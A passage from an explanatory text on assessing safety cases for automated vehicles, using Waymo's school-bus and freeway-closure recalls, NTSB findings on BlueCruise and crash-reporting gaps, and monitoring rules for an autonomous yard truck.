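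The hazard log, which lists each hazard and how the manufacturer dealt with it, shows where the safety case depends on people paying attention. An assessor can search it for phrases such as "operator will monitor" and "staff will remain aware". An entry closed on that basis should name the person, the cue they respond to and how many seconds they have to act. If it doesn't, the assessor should reopen it.

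Next, the assessor should ask for drill results. Without them, the supervisor gets no credit in the calculation. Manufacturers tend to offer training records instead, but these only show who attended a course.

It also helps to trace each safeguard back to the sensors, computer, power supply and map it relies on. The truck's person detector, its blur check and the supervisor's video all use the same cameras, so a single fog bank can defeat all three, even if a table lists them separately and the supplier calls them defence in depth.

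An assessor should watch an engineer try to break each operating limit. Ford's BlueCruise would have failed this test in roadworks. According to the NTSB, a reduced speed limit there does not restrict hands-free driving, and it affects the car's speed only if the driver has turned on an optional function. The car doesn't record whether that function was on, so an investigator can't check afterwards.

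Finally, the assessor should look for any point where a person can cancel a safe state. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

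Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the assistant's mistake was not unusual. But the car had already stopped, and waiting another minute would have done little harm. A safety case for this arrangement should state how often assistants answer such questions wrongly and what protects the children when they do. On the yard truck, the scanner is still a backup if a supervisor wrongly clears the truck to move.

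### A school-bus fix under investigation

A safety case has to stay true after release, as the software and its surroundings change. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, Waymo's cars had long had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and they drove on.

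The old feature predated the release, and the new prediction method may well have been better in general, so neither was obviously dangerous on its own. A test of the method alone could easily have missed the problem, which is why each update should be tested on the whole machine.

Waymo noticed a rise in such events and installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It also pointed out that the cars could still detect people while passing a bus. This is only partly reassuring, because a stopped bus can hide a child from the sensors, as a trailer can hide a worker.

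In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether Waymo's fix was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. School districts documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

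The weekly rate of incidents could have fallen a lot after the fix, even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query opened almost a year later. To calculate how often the cars failed to wait for a school bus, outsiders would also need to know how many they waited for correctly, and Waymo's recall report doesn't include that number.

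Waymo's defence has a similar weakness. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the company's statement that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. However, the first event in Waymo's own recall report didn't lead to a citation, so violations can occur without citations. Schools also close for much of the summer.

The January incident in Austin happened after the fix and had a different immediate cause: the assistant gave a wrong answer. A recall that removes one cause can leave the hazard in place. The claim to test is that the car stays still while the stop arm is out, whatever might otherwise make it move. If Waymo could show 3,000 independent encounters with stopped school buses and no violations, that would support a violation rate below one in 1,000 encounters.

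### Closed freeway lanes and California's restriction

Waymo's cars also kept entering closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another report that Waymo submitted, describes these incidents up to June and covers 3,871 vehicles.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix in which cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned roadworks | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
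| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction near San Francisco | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software | Freeway driving resumed from 25 June |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) is the source for the November incident. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed the company's permit on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway driving in every market, although the order covers only California. The restriction will stay until the company corrects the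 problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

The June update was meant to help the software recognise roadworks, weigh them more heavily against other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and enabled remote assistants to help more. Most of these measures work only if the software recognises the closure or a person steps in. Slowing down is better because it reduces the harm even when the software is unsure, but it still needs some sign of roadworks. Staying off freeways is the only measure that works without any recognition.

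Waymo took that approach with floods. It recalled its software in May 2026 because its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA says the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. This reduced service on wet days, but the cars had to judge fewer flooded lanes.

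The seven cars in May also show how a fleet differs from a group of human drivers. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake on the same night, whereas one person may correctly read a row of cones that the previous driver misread. Waymo can update every car within weeks, but a bad update spreads just as widely. A fleet operator therefore needs a way to restrict all its vehicles at once, and a rule for when to do so.

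Later in November, Waymo filed two more recalls, according to The Machine Record, which keeps a register of robot incidents and published *NHTSA opened a recall query*. One recall covers closed freeway lanes, and its remedy is still in development. The other covers intersections where a person directs traffic. Before lifting its restriction, California could reasonably ask how many closures the new software has handled without an error, and what stops a car that fails to recognise the next one. About 300 independent closures without an error would support a failure rate below one in 100, which is still high for a large fleet.

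### Learning about failures in the field

A manufacturer can correct its safety case only if it hears about failures. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds of impact. The NTSB examined these reports while investigating the two fatal BlueCruise crashes. By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total. Ford had filed 35, and nine carmakers had filed fewer than ten each.

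These numbers don't show that Teslas crash more often. Tesla's cars send it crash data automatically, which is how it learned of 83% of the crashes it reported. Ford's data programmes were not designed for this purpose and don't transmit whether an airbag has gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online message board, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month afterwards, when the NTSB asked about it.

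More than half of new cars from nine other large carmakers have the features needed for partial automation, so the NTSB concluded that crashes involving these systems are probably under-reported. It recommended that NHTSA require new cars with these systems to notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes. Until then, a carmaker with few reports may have safe cars or may not know about their crashes. A regulator that judges companies by their totals would punish the one that collects the most data.

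The yard truck should likewise send its records to the manufacturer, including near misses. The most informative event is a scanner stop for a person whom the detector had not reported. If the claims in the safety case are right, the detector will miss someone in the fenced yard about once in 83 years on average. The chance of at least one such stop in the first year is then about 1.2%, so if one happens, the manufacturer should suspect the claims before blaming bad luck.

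The number of people who encounter the truck is another good indicator. The safety case allows an average of one a month, and at that rate four or more in a single month would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The manufacturer and the depot should agree before delivery on what to do if that happens, because a manager deciding on a busy day will be tempted to keep the truck running. A sensible rule is to keep it parked until someone has found out how people are getting in.
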